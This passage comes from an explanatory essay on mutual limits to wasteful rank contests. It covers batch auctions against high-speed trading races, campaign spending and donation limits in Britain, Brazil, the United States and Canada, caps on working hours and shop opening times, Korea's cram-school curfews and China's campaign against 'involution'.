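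In the model, the exchanges face a prisoner's dilemma in which their cooperation hurts the public. Suppose latency arbitrage is worth $100 million a year, and there are three exchanges and six fast trading firms. The exchanges can collect at most $30 million of it by selling speed, or $10 million each, because the trading firms can threaten to take their business to another exchange. A single exchange that switched to batch auctions would win all the trading and could charge investors for what they saved, earning at least $83 million a year. If a second exchange also switched, competition would drive both exchanges' fees to zero, and no exchange could make money selling speed anymore.

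| One exchange's yearly profit | Both rivals stay continuous | A rival runs batch auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays continuous | $10 million | 0 |
| Switches to batch auctions | $83 million | 0 |

The decision therefore depends on how soon the others would follow. At a discount rate of 10%, earning $10 million a year for ever is worth about $110 million today. An exchange would give that up for two years as the only batch exchange, which bring in about $159 million, but not for one year, which brings in $83 million. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest that a regulator could give the first exchange to switch a short period of exclusivity. They think this would work as well as ordering all exchanges to change, which the SEC's chair said in 2014 she was reluctant to do.

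If the model is right, an exchange that limits the contest for speed would attract participants, whereas the PGA Tour lost stars to LIV's money. A fast trader has no reason to leave for an exchange that investors have deserted, because there would be no slower orders to pick off.

Past attempts at reform fit the theory fairly well. The Chicago Stock Exchange, which proposed the asymmetric delay, had a very small share of trading and little revenue from selling speed to lose. IEX was a newcomer and, as the brokerage Themis Trading pointed out at the time, sold neither data feeds nor space beside its computers. But the theory assumes that investors notice the saving and move at once. In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan (2019) thinks batch auctions could also make crashes less severe, and calls for market experiments to find out why they have not caught on and what academic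 research may be missing.

### Taiwan's switch

One large exchange, the Taiwan Stock Exchange, ran batch auctions until 23 March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. Between 2010 and 2014 it had shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps, and Twu and Wang (2018, *Call auction frequency and market quality*) found that this made the market work better. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the exchange expected continuous trading to be more efficient and wanted investors to see prices before they traded as well as afterwards.

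The date complicated research because stock markets worldwide were crashing as Covid-19 spread. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) therefore matched the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar ones in South Korea, where the pandemic had taken a comparable course. They compared November 2019 through January 2020 with May through July 2020, leaving out the worst of the crash.

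| Measure | Change in Taiwan relative to Korea |
|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to better-timed orders | +36.4% |
| Market makers' other costs and profits | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | +5.1% |
| Volume of trading | +5.8% |
| Volatility within the day | +5.4% |

The theory of latency arbitrage predicts the result in the first row but omits the effect in the second. Market makers who can trade at any moment may not have to hold unwanted shares for as long, and this saving offset part of their losses. For the least-traded third of companies, it offset all of the losses, and trading became no more expensive. Prices did not clearly reflect information any better after the switch. The estimate that London investors would save 17% includes only the losses to races, so the true saving from batch auctions could be smaller.

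The rise in volume suggests another reason for exchanges to favor continuous trading, at least where they depend on trading fees. Indriawan and colleagues attribute the rise to the races, which generate trades even if the higher cost deters some investors.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) examines the same switch and reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong over a full year before and after the switch. It reports that the number of shares on offer near the market price rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, volatility over two-minute periods fell by 18%, and volume rose by 15%. It estimates that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year.

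The 15% figure is weaker than it looks because it subtracts Hong Kong's 80% rise in trading from Taiwan's 95%. Relative to Hong Kong, volume in Taiwan grew by about 8%, close to the estimate based on Korea. A more serious weakness is that Citadel Securities uses short-term volatility as a stand-in for spreads under the auction system, and its lower estimate of the saving rests on a fall from 0.0147% to 0.0139%. The Korean comparison deserves more weight because it measures trading costs more directly and avoids the weeks of the crash, though neither comparison can fully separate the effects of the new rules from those of the pandemic.

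Citadel Securities has an obvious interest in the outcome, but batch auctions have real drawbacks that do not depend on the Taiwan case. Between auctions a trader sees no firm price and cannot know whether an order will go through, which makes it risky to buy in one market and sell in another. If traders bid for more shares than are offered at the final price, the exchange has to ration them, and traders who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want. *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction* (Ge and Yang, 2025) finds, in a model, that batching makes shares easier to trade but prices more volatile.

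These costs also grow with the interval between auctions. Taiwan held auctions every five seconds, while Budish, Cramton and Shim's example uses an interval of a tenth of a second, which exposes a waiting trader to far less risk. Taiwan also taxes share sales at 0.3%, which probably discouraged traders from racing for small gains. The switch is therefore better evidence about leaving slow auctions than about adopting fast ones.

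### Where batch auctions operate now

Fast auctions exist, mostly alongside continuous trading. BATS, now part of Cboe, opened a periodic auction market in Europe in 2015. Each auction begins only when orders could match and lasts at most a tenth of a second. Such markets grew after the European Union in 2018 capped trading in dark pools, which are venues that hide orders until they have traded. Many traders apparently came to the auctions to hide large orders, and protection from fast rivals was a secondary benefit. The auctions also take their permitted range of prices from the continuous exchanges, so their success does not prove that a market could work without continuous trading.

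In the United States, Cboe received permission in March 2021 to hold periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, alongside the continuous order book. OneChronos, a private trading venue that opened in 2022, holds auctions several times a second. The main American exchanges still trade continuously and use auctions only to open and close the trading day.

The Ethereum blockchain has gone further than stock exchanges, for its own reasons, and already handles transactions in batches, called blocks, about every twelve seconds. But within each block, trades on most crypto exchanges execute one after another at changing prices, and whoever assembles the block chooses their order. A trader who spots a large purchase on its way can pay to buy just before it and sell just after. Traders therefore still compete to go first, but by bidding for position in the block instead of by being faster.

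CoW Protocol, a trading system that started in 2021, groups customers' orders into batches, and firms called solvers compete to offer the best terms for each batch. Customers who trade the same pair of currencies in a batch get the same price, so a customer gains nothing by being placed ahead of another. Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange for derivatives, keeps a continuous order book but processes cancellations before orders that would take a standing offer. This gives market makers much the same protection as the delay that the SEC refused to let Cboe introduce.

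## Campaign spending limits

Legislators who limit campaign spending have a conflict of interest, because they write the rules for a contest in which they compete. Stock exchanges have a similar conflict, because they could end the race for trading speed but earn money from it. Campaign money also pays for political speech, so courts have struck down limits that would raise no legal difficulty in motor racing.

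### Limits on spending and limits on giving

A spending limit caps what a candidate, party or other group may spend on a campaign, while a contribution limit caps what one donor may give. A candidate under a contribution limit can still outspend a rival by finding more donors, so the limit makes escalation harder but doesn't stop it.

Britain has long limited spending but not the size of donations. A donation cap would have substantially reduced British parties' income around the 2024 election, according to modelling by Ryan (2026), in *How might a cap on donations affect political party income in the UK?*

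The United States does the reverse because of *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court reviewed a law that limited both contributions and spending. The Court upheld the contribution limits because a donor may give a large sum in exchange for political favors. It struck down the spending limits because almost every way of reaching voters costs money, so a cap reduces how much candidates can say and how many people hear them. Harvey (2019) studied elections to the House of Representatives and concluded that the distinction between contributions and spending has little empirical foundation.

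Under American law, preventing corruption or its appearance is now the only valid reason for restricting campaign money. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that Congress may not restrict spending to reduce the amount of money in politics or to level the playing field. Those are the main reasons for limiting any positional contest, so Frank's argument for mutual limits cannot legally justify them in American elections.

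*Buckley* did allow voluntary limits, but these cannot restrain candidates who expect to raise much more without them. Presidential candidates could receive public money if they agreed to spend no more than a set amount. In 2008 Barack Obama declined the money for the general election, raised far more from donors, and beat John McCain, who had accepted a limit of $84 million. No major-party nominee has accepted the offer since.

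### Britain since 1883

After a corrupt and expensive election in 1880, Britain's two main parties together passed the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883. It capped each candidate's spending and required candidates to submit receipts within 28 days of the election. The Home Office compiled the accounts and opened them to every member of the House of Commons, so rivals could check one another's spending. Offenders risked fines, prison or a ban from future elections.

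The limit depends on the number of voters and the type of constituency:

limit = a + b × voters, plus c + d × voters in county (mostly rural) seats.

Governments changed these four numbers twelve times between 1885 and 2010. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (Fouirnaies, 2016) uses those changes and records of more than 58,000 candidates to estimate the effects of the limits. Reforms in 1917, 1929 and 1948 reduced the limits more in counties than in boroughs (mostly urban seats), so Fouirnaies could compare how the two kinds of seat changed. Directly comparing seats with high and low limits would mislead, because a larger seat has a higher limit and may attract more candidates anyway. Liberal, Conservative and Labour politicians each introduced one of the three reforms, which makes a partisan motive less likely.

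| Outcome | Effect of a £100,000 higher limit, in 2018 prices |
|---|---|
| Total spending by all candidates | +£69,000 |
| Average spending per candidate | +£43,000 |
| Number of candidates | −0.37 |
| Incumbent's share of spending | +13 percentage points |
| Incumbent's share of votes | +15 percentage points |
| Upper-class share of candidates | +11 percentage points, not statistically significant |

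The average limit over the period was about £38,000, so a rise of £100,000 would be more than twice the limit itself. At the same rate, a £10,000 rise would add £4,300 to the average campaign's spending and mean one fewer candidate for every 27 seats. The method assumes that county politics was not changing for other reasons. MPs justified the larger cuts by citing better rural transport, which could also have affected elections. But the results hold when Fouirnaies allows counties and boroughs to follow separate trends.

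The published version, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020), extends the data to 2019 and more than 70,000 candidates. It again finds that higher limits mean more expensive campaigns, fewer candidates and stronger incumbents. Candidates spend the extra money mainly on advertising, and Labour candidates are hurt most.

A British election could cost as much as 20,000 average adult incomes in the nineteenth century, compared with about 500 in recent years, according to CEPR, a network of economists, which attributes much of the fall to limits on candidates' spending. But candidates now spend an average of only a third of the legal maximum, down from 75%, so the limit no longer restrains most of them. Some of the spending may also have moved to the national parties, which had no limit of their own until 2000.

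### Brazil's 2015 reform

Brazil had no limit on total campaign spending until a corruption scandal revealed that politicians had financed campaigns with money diverted from public contracts. In 2015 the Supreme Court banned corporate donations, and Congress capped what candidates could spend. In *Money and Politics*, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017) studied how the caps affected the 2016 mayoral elections.

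A candidate for mayor could spend R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70% of the highest amount any candidate in the municipality had spent in 2012, whichever was larger. The two limits were equal where the top spender in 2012 had spent about R$142,900. But the government then raised the flat limits by 8% for inflation since 2015, and the limits based on 2012 spending by 34% for inflation since 2012. A municipality whose top spender had spent R$142,000 therefore got a limit of about R$108,000, while one whose top spender had spent R$143,000 got about R$134,000.

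Towns just below and just above that point should otherwise be very similar, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the limit. The corporate donation ban cannot explain it, because the ban applied everywhere. Avis and colleagues found that a 25% lower limit led to 9% more candidates, and that the average candidate was 40% less wealthy. The average race had three candidates, so that is roughly one extra candidate in every four towns. The re-election rate was 11 percentage points lower under the stricter limit, a large effect given that 48% of the mayors who sought re-election in 2016 won. The winners were also less wealthy and put less of their own money into their campaigns.

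The limit changed who ran and who won, but the later version, also called *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022), found no significant short-run improvement in education or health. The method also provides little evidence about large cities, where campaigns cost far more than R$143,000.

### Why total spending fell

Che and Gale showed that a cap can raise total spending by encouraging a weaker rival who would otherwise have given up. In Britain, by contrast, total spending fell by about 69p for each £1 cut from the limit. The model that Avis and colleagues use helps explain the difference. In their model, a candidate's chance of winning depends on their share of all spending, adjusted for quality, so the highest spender can lose.

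Suppose three equally good candidates, an incumbent, a challenger and an outsider, each value the office at R$900,000. Raising each real takes the challenger twice as much effort as the incumbent, and the outsider 3.2 times as much.

| | Spending without a limit | Chance of winning | Spending with a limit of R$135,000 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | R$200,000 | 67% | R$135,000 | 51% |
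| Challenger | R$100,000 | 33% | R$109,000 | 42% |
| Outsider | Does not run | 0 | R$18,000 | 7% |
| Total | R$300,000 | | R$262,000 | |

The limit encourages the weaker candidates here too. The challenger spends R$9,000 more and the outsider enters the race, but the incumbent spends R$65,000 less, so total spending falls. The outsider has the most difficulty raising money, which fits the larger and less wealthy field in Brazil. Avis and colleagues show that a limit need not reduce total spending if candidates also differ in quality. The British figures are averages, so total spending may still have risen in some races.

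### Outside groups in the United States

British and Brazilian limits apply to the candidates' own spending. The United States limits donations instead, and candidates may spend as much as they can raise. The donation limits have been easy to get around. A donor may give a candidate $7,000 in total for the primary and the general election. Donors gave parties much larger sums, known as soft money, until Congress stopped this in 2002, but donations to outside groups remained unlimited.

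In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to pay for advertisements about candidates at any time before an election. A lower court ruled the same year that groups may accept donations of any size if they spend only independently of candidates' campaigns. These groups, called super PACs, can spend without limit to support a candidate.

In the 2026 elections, outside groups spent $3.69 billion on 474 House and Senate races, more than the $3.33 billion the candidates raised, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The 25 largest donors to these groups gave at least $1.03 billion. By mid-October, outside groups had paid for more than half of the advertising in over 70% of competitive congressional races, according to Political Wire's *Spending by Outside Groups Crosses $1 Billion* (2026). Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented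 Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* reports that corporations spent a record $646 million on federal politics in the cycle.

Greenwood (2026) reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* that political advertising of all kinds passed $12 billion, making the 2026 midterm cycle the first to exceed a presidential one. A donor who has reached the $7,000 limit and wants to spend more has to use another channel. Not all of the outside money is diverted in this way, since some donors would have paid for their own advertisements even if they could have given candidates more.

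The substitution also changes what the money buys. Semblen reports that outside groups spent 68% of their money opposing candidates rather than supporting them. Voters know less about who is paying, too. Groups that do not disclose their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, nearly double the record set in 2020, according to the Brennan Center, a research institute that favours tighter rules.

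### When a leaky limit still helps

A limit can be useful even if donors can get around it. *Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform* (Pastine and Pastine, 2013) models two lobbyists competing for a politician's favor in an all-pay auction. Each can give money directly to the politician up to a limit, or give any amount to an outside group. Money given to the group is worth less to the politician, who does not control it.

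For example, suppose one lobbyist would gain $1 million if a policy stays as it is, and the other would gain $800,000 if it changes. The politician prefers to keep the policy but will change it if the second lobbyist's support is worth at least $200,000 more than the first's. A dollar given to an outside group is worth 50 cents to the politician. The model then gives these results:

| Limit on direct donations | Chance that money changes the decision | Average total given |
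|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | $525,000 |
| $400,000 | 22.5% | $355,000 |
| No direct donations allowed | 30.0% | $340,000 |

The $400,000 limit mainly burdens the lobbyist who wants to change the politician's mind. That lobbyist has to outbid the policy's defender by $200,000, so it reaches the limit first and must pay double for any further influence. The defender can rely entirely on direct donations. A complete ban makes both lobbyists pay double, which removes some of the defender's advantage.

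The ban minimizes total giving but allows money more influence than the moderate limit does. Pastine and Pastine also find cases where a stricter limit increases total giving while reducing influence. Total giving is therefore a poor measure of whether a limit works.

The result also depends on outside money being less useful than direct donations. If the two were equally useful, the limit would have no effect, and money would again change the decision 37.5% of the time. Pastine and Pastine suggest that, because *Citizens United* made outside spending more effective, raising the limit on direct donations without abolishing it might reduce lobbyists' influence.

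### The 2026 ruling on party spending

Until 2026, Congress limited what an American party could spend in consultation with a candidate, though the party could spend as much as it liked on the candidate's behalf if it acted independently. The limits allowed a national party committee to spend at most $130,600 on a House race and about $4.1 million on a Senate race in the largest state. On 30 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down these limits by six votes to three, overruling its 2001 decision.

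The government had previously defended the limits as a way to stop donors from using parties to get around the limit on gifts to candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, held that other rules prevent this with less harm to speech. Donors may not earmark gifts to a party for a particular candidate beyond the candidate limit, and parties must disclose their donors and spending. Most states largely allow coordinated party spending in their own elections, and the majority saw no evidence that it had led to corruption there.

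Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that a party can now act as a second bank account for a campaign. A donor can give a candidate up to $7,000 directly, but can give a party as much as half a million dollars to pay the candidate's bills. In Pastine and Pastine's terms, the ruling makes money that bypasses the limit almost as useful as a direct donation.

The majority also argued that the old limits had weakened parties relative to outside groups. It noted that in the 2024 cycle political action committees (PACs), a category that includes super PACs, raised $15.7 billion and parties $2.7 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the PAC total includes services such as ActBlue and WinRed that pass small donations on to candidates. But the argument shows how substitution can undermine a whole system of limits, since donors moved their money to outside groups and the parties' resulting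 weakness became a reason to remove another limit. In *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the law firm Covington expects the ruling to shift spending power towards the national parties. Outside groups still may not coordinate their spending with candidates beyond the existing limits.

### Free speech and Canada's limit on third parties

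The free-speech objection is stronger for campaign spending limits than for limits on other contests for rank. Unlike an extra hour in a wind tunnel, an advertisement may tell voters something they did not know, even if a rival's advertisement cancels its effect on the result. A group campaigning on an issue may also achieve its aim by getting candidates to talk about it, whoever wins.

The objection is even stronger when limits cover outside spending, because they then restrict people who are not running for office. Ontario had no limits on election advertising by third parties, such as unions and campaign groups, until 2017. In 2014, third parties spent $8.64 million, or 17% of all election spending, according to The Canadian Press' *Top court finds Ontario spending limits on third-party election ads unconstitutional* (2025). Ontario later limited each third party to $600,000 of political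 advertising over the twelve months before an election period, and to $24,000 in any one district. Political parties could spend $1 million in the last six of those months and any amount in the first six.

The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc.* (2025), struck down the twelve-month limit by five votes to four. The majority relied on the right to vote, reasoning that voters need information to choose according to their preferences and that the law let parties drown out everyone else for a year. Because the majority objected to an imbalance between speakers, its reasoning leaves room for a limit that treats parties and third parties more evenly. The American court in *Buckley* rejected the aim of balancing speakers at all.

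### Do limits protect incumbents?

Voters already know the person in office, so a challenger may need to spend more to become equally well known. A low limit could make that impossible, and incumbents who write the rules would have good reason to set a low limit.

Evidence on candidate limits suggests instead that they weaken incumbents. Stricter limits made Brazilian mayors less likely to win again, and looser ones helped British incumbents. Fouirnaies also followed individual British candidates before and after they won a seat. Holding the seat added about 2.5 percentage points to their vote on average, and a £100,000 higher limit increased that advantage by about 2 points. This effect is in the same direction as the 15-point effect on incumbents' total vote share, but much smaller. Avis and colleagues report that an earlier study of Canadian elections by Milligan and Rekkas also found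 that higher limits went with more spending by incumbents, fewer candidates and lower turnout. Apparently, incumbents' advantage in raising money matters more than challengers' need to become known. A limit too low to pay for a basic campaign could still protect incumbents, but none of these studies tests one.

Governing parties can also gain by raising a limit. In 2023, Britain's Conservative government raised the limit on national party spending from about £19.5 million to about £34 million to make up for inflation since 2000. Candidates' limits rose by about 30%, to roughly £17,000 in an average borough seat, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* In the previous four elections, the Conservatives had spent 80–97% of the party limit and Labour only 42–69%, so the increase seemed likely to help only the Conservatives, as Byline Times'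 *Outside the system* (2023) argued. The Electoral Commission, the independent regulator, said it had seen no evidence to support the change.

The advantage did not last. Labour won in 2024 after spending about £30 million, while the Conservatives spent about £24 million, and both sums exceeded the old limit. Rayner and Haigh's *Letter to the Electoral Commission* (2026) reports that all parties together spent £94 million, a British record. The two ministers, writing for the Labour government, said that the limits on parties and candidates were too high and asked the Commission for recommendations by July 2027. Nation.Cymru's *Elections watchdog reviews spending limits amid debate over Reform UK's £72m* (2026) reports that the review is taking place during a dispute over record donations to Reform UK, a rival party. A lower limit would therefore restrain a well-funded opponent of the government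 that asked for it.

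## Limits on working hours and shop opening hours

Employees who want a promotion often compete by working longer hours, much as election candidates compete by spending more money. Managers can rarely observe commitment directly, so they judge it by who stays late. If everyone stays later, the ranking hardly changes and everyone has less free time. Shops can compete in a similar way by staying open longer than their rivals. Governments have tried to limit both contests by capping the working week and fixing closing times.

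### The rat race

The standard model of the contest over hours comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976). As Rebitzer and Taylor describe it in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives*, workers on a production line share the reward for their joint output. Some like to work hard and others don't, but the employer cannot tell them apart and pays them all the same, so the hard workers subsidise the rest. A firm can drive the others away by running its line faster than even the hard workers like, because the others dislike the speed still more. No firm can slow its line alone, because it would attract everyone looking for an easier job.

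Partners in large law firms share the profits, so each wants new partners who will keep working hard after promotion. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) argue in *Rat Race Redux* that these firms therefore use the long hours of associates, their salaried junior lawyers, to decide whom to promote.

Suppose some associates would ideally work 50 hours a week and others 40. An associate who works h hours loses (h − ideal hours)², and a partnership is worth 225 on the same scale. If the firm promotes anyone who works 50 hours, the 40-hour lawyers will work 50 too, because they lose 100 and gain 225. Their loss reaches 225 at 55 hours, so the firm requires slightly more than that. The 50-hour lawyers then work about five hours more than they would like, only to show that they are not 40-hour lawyers. If a partnership becomes worth 400, the required week rises to about 60 hours.

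A cap of 50 hours would end this overwork but also remove the firm's way of telling the two groups apart. The 40-hour lawyers, who used to stay out of the contest, would now work 50 hours to get promoted. Che and Gale's weaker bidder reacts to a cap on bids in the same way. Caps on hours therefore work best where few people want short hours. Rebitzer and Taylor point out that in such a profession, a single firm offering shorter hours would attract everyone who wants them. If every firm offered them, they argue, each would get only a few of these people, and all the firms would be better off.

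### What the law firms' associates wanted

Landers and colleagues surveyed associates at two large firms on the American East Coast. Most said they would prefer shorter hours with a matching cut in pay, but their willingness to cut back depended on the hours other associates worked. The survey also found that partners took long hours as a sign of an associate's motivation. Both findings are consistent with a rat race, though two firms are a small sample of the profession.

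Law firms typically require 1,800 to 2,000 billable hours a year and often pay bonuses for more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*. Lawyers still wanted shorter hours in surveys conducted after the 1996 study. In an unscientific survey reported in 2007 by ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% of 2,377 respondents would have taken a pay cut for fewer billable hours. More than half of the over 500 young associates surveyed in 2024 by the recruiter Major, Lindsey & Africa would have done the same, according to WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024). These surveys show that lawyers feel overworked, but only the 1996 study also included a question about how their choice depended on everyone else's hours.

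The contest seems to matter most early in a career. Among the partners Bloomberg Law describes, billable hours alone had no statistically significant link with pay. Rebitzer and Taylor cite a study by Dora Gicheva of people who had taken the entrance test for business school. Longer hours when young went with faster wage growth later, but only among those who worked at least 48 hours a week.

### Do people work longer because others do?

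Wayne Eastman, a management professor at Rutgers University, asked 104 people how long they would work if others worked a given number of hours. Rutgers' *Keeping Up with the Joneses' Work Hours* gives the average answers:

| Weekly hours others work | Weekly hours the respondent would work |
|---|---|
| 30 | 41 |
| 40 | 46 |
| 50 | 50.5 |
| 60 | 54.7 |

Only about a quarter of respondents would have ignored the others' hours. But each ten-hour rise in others' hours adds only about four or five hours to the respondent's own, so if everyone behaved like the average respondent, hours would settle at about 51 a week. Respondents said that beyond 50 they would put their families and the rest of their lives first. Women consistently gave answers two or three hours lower than men's, so a workplace where everyone matches the others' hours suits them less well.

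These answers are about imaginary choices, but some evidence comes from real ones. Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, cite a study of women whose sisters did not have jobs. A woman was 16–25% more likely to work outside the home if her sister's husband earned more than her own husband. This fits Frank's point about houses and holidays, that concern for rank makes people work longer than they would like.

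*Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) reports a field experiment that directly tested the effect of rivalry. Students received $25 for testing a computer program and could leave after ten minutes or stay for up to forty. On fixed pay, 7% stayed the full forty minutes, compared with 55% when the most productive of four workers won an extra $30. A piece rate, which paid each student for their own output, lengthened work about as much, so the experiment shows that incentive pay makes people work longer whether or not they have a rival. However, workers on a piece rate take nothing from each other, whereas three of the four contestants worked longer for a prize they did not get.

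The employer benefited from the contest, as effort rose by more than 80% and the cost per unit of output fell by over 30%. A cap on hours would have prevented that extra output, so the value of a cap depends on whether the extra hours produce something useful or merely show which worker is keenest.

### Opt-outs and false timesheets

Since 1993 European Union law has limited the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime. Britain, then a member, insisted on an exception that lets countries allow individual workers to agree to longer hours. The law forbids employers from punishing anyone who refuses.

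In a rat race, though, an ambitious recruit signs the opt-out even without a threat from the employer, because refusing would suggest a preference for short hours. An individual right to exceed the cap therefore undoes the mutual restraint that Frank's argument relies on. The opt-out also makes the cap more workable where long hours have a cause other than a rat race. After the European Court of Justice ruled in 2000 and 2003 that doctors' time on call in a hospital counts as work, several countries adopted the opt-out to keep their hospitals staffed.

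American trainee doctors have no general opt-out from limits on their hours, but they record those hours themselves. In 2003 the council that accredits their training programmes limited them to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and restricted the length of shifts. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues followed 1,278 first-year trainees during the next year, and 83.6% reported breaking the limits in at least one month. Trainees have also admitted in surveys to entering false hours. A programme that breaks the rules can lose its accreditation, which would damage the careers of the trainees who reported the problem. A doctor who stays late after signing out may leave no record of it, unlike a club that hides payments above a salary cap.

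### When every shop stays open later

Later closing, like faster trading on a stock exchange, may mostly decide who gets a sale that would have happened anyway. Suppose two shops each sell goods worth €1,000 a day and keep 30% after paying for the goods. Staying open from six until eight costs €40. A shop that does so alone takes €200 of sales from its rival, but if both do it, neither sells more than before. One shop's daily profit is then as follows:

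| | Rival closes at six | Rival closes at eight |
|---|---|---|
| Close at six | €300 | €240 |
| Close at eight | €320 | €260 |

Each shop earns €20 more by staying open, whatever its rival does, but when both stay open, each ends up €40 worse off than if both had closed at six. A closing law would therefore save them €80 in total. The shops would prefer the later hours only if those hours brought each of them more than €133 of new sales. The table leaves out customers, however. If people who work until six would together pay more than €80 to shop later, the law would cost the public more than it saved the shops.

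Germany had one of Europe's strictest shop-closing laws. Under the federal act of 1956, shops generally had to close by 6:30 p.m. on weekdays and by 2 p.m. on most Saturdays. Parliament moved weekday closing to 8 p.m. in 1996 and did the same for Saturdays in 2003. A constitutional reform in 2006 gave the states power over closing hours. Most states, including Berlin, soon allowed shops to open around the clock, or nearly so, from Monday to Saturday, while Bavaria and Saarland kept the 8 p.m. limit.

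Economists could compare states that changed their rules with states that did not. Mario Bossler and Michael Oberfichtner found that longer hours raised employment in food shops by 0.4 workers per shop, or 3–4%. All of the increase was in part-time jobs. Charlotte Senftleben-König studied retailing as a whole and found a moderate fall in employment, which she linked to the loss of small shops. Both results could be right if supermarkets hired evening staff while smaller shops selling other goods lost customers.

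The extra jobs in food shops do not show whether longer hours were worthwhile. A zero-sum contest would also create jobs, because shops would need staff until eight, and their wages would be part of the wasted €80. Sales are better evidence. Maarten Goos found that American shops took in more revenue and hired more people after states repealed laws that had closed them on Sundays. Some of that revenue may have come from businesses the laws had not covered, but the affected shops did more than take customers from one another. Christos Genakos and Svetoslav Danchev compared 30 European countries between 1999 and 2013 and found that freer Sunday trading raised retail employment by about 7–9%, mainly because new firms entered. Owners would have little reason to open new shops if longer hours only added to costs.

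Longer hours can still hurt some customers. Georges Tanguay, Luc Vallée and Paul Lanoie found that prices rose at large food stores when Quebec relaxed its rules in the early 1990s. They reasoned that people who now had time to reach a large store would pay more to shop there. Longer hours also reduce the advantage of small shops that had relied on evening customers. Britain's Sunday rule, in force since 1994, protects this advantage by limiting shops larger than 280 square metres to six hours while letting smaller ones set their own hours. This handicaps the stronger competitors, much as Formula One gives its leading teams less wind-tunnel time.

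Compliance with closing laws is easy to check, since anyone can see whether a shop is open, but trade moves to whatever the law exempts. In Germany, railway stations and petrol stations could sell to travellers after hours, and many grew into small supermarkets. Trade can also move to online shops, which never close. The German limit on Sunday trading has lasted longer than the weekday limit because the constitution protects Sunday as a day of rest. In 2009 the Constitutional Court struck down a Berlin rule that let shops open on all four Sundays before Christmas. Besides saving shops money, a common day off lets families and friends be free at the same time.

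### South Korea's curfew on cram schools

South Korean pupils compete for places at a few prestigious universities. Most take private lessons, many at cram schools called *hagwon*. A lesson may teach something useful, but the number of places does not grow when everyone studies later into the night. The government banned most private tutoring in 1980, and the Constitutional Court overturned the ban in 2000 as an excessive restriction on parents and children.

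Local authorities in South Korea have limited how late cram schools can stay open. Seoul requires them to close by 10 p.m., and the Constitutional Court upheld such curfews in 2009. That year the government began paying people to report cram schools that broke the rules.

Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi studied the curfew in *Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* (2016) and found no significant reduction in total tutoring hours or spending. Pupils spent less time at cram schools, but families turned to other kinds of tutoring. Inspectors can see a class running after curfew, but not a tutor in a family's home or an online lesson. Private tutors also cost more than classes, so a curfew on classes can favour richer families. In 2024 South Korean families spent 29.2 trillion won (about $20 billion) on private education, then a record, even though the number of pupils was falling.

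### China's campaign against "involution"

The Chinese word *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", describes competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. People first applied it to study and office work, and the Chinese government later adopted it for price wars between companies.

The best-known example in working hours is "996", a schedule from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry published ten model cases on overtime and declared such schedules illegal. In one case, a courier company dismissed a man after he refused to work this schedule, and an arbitration panel awarded him 8,000 yuan, about $1,200. Chinese law allows at most 36 hours of overtime a month. Even with two hours of breaks a day, a 996 worker exceeds that limit within two weeks.

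In 2021 the courts restated an old rule that employers had ignored, and enforcement still depended largely on workers who were willing to complain about their employer. Employees at Chinese companies worked an average of about 49 hours a week in 2024, according to official statistics. In early 2025 some large manufacturers began sending staff home by a set time. Midea, which makes household appliances, told office workers to leave by 6:20 p.m., and the drone maker DJI set a limit of 9 p.m. An employer can enforce such a limit by switching off the lights, but the limit covers only its own staff.

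The campaign against price wars has more legal force. In June 2025 China amended its Anti-Unfair Competition Law to bar online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, effective 15 October. The rule is aimed at price wars in which the platform chooses the discount and a restaurant or shop pays for it. It does not stop a platform from paying for discounts itself.

Food delivery companies did that in 2025. The online retailer JD.com entered the market in February, and its larger rivals Meituan and Alibaba responded with subsidies of their own. Regulators summoned the companies in May and July, and on 1 August all three promised to restrain their spending. Meituan nevertheless lost 18.6 billion yuan (about $2.6 billion) in the third quarter, after earning 12.9 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. In January 2026 the government opened an investigation into competition in the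 industry.

Subsidies give customers cheaper meals, so they are not simply wasted like the hours of a 996 worker. The platforms would gain from a truce, as sports clubs gain from a salary cap, and part of that gain would come from customers. The case for intervening is stronger where restaurants have to pay for the discounts or couriers take risks to deliver more orders. Ending price wars across the economy is harder than restraining three delivery companies. Chinese producer prices fell by 2.6% in 2025, partly because factories could make more than customers wanted to buy, and a ban on selling below cost does not reduce that spare capacity.

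## Sumptuary laws and taxes on status spending

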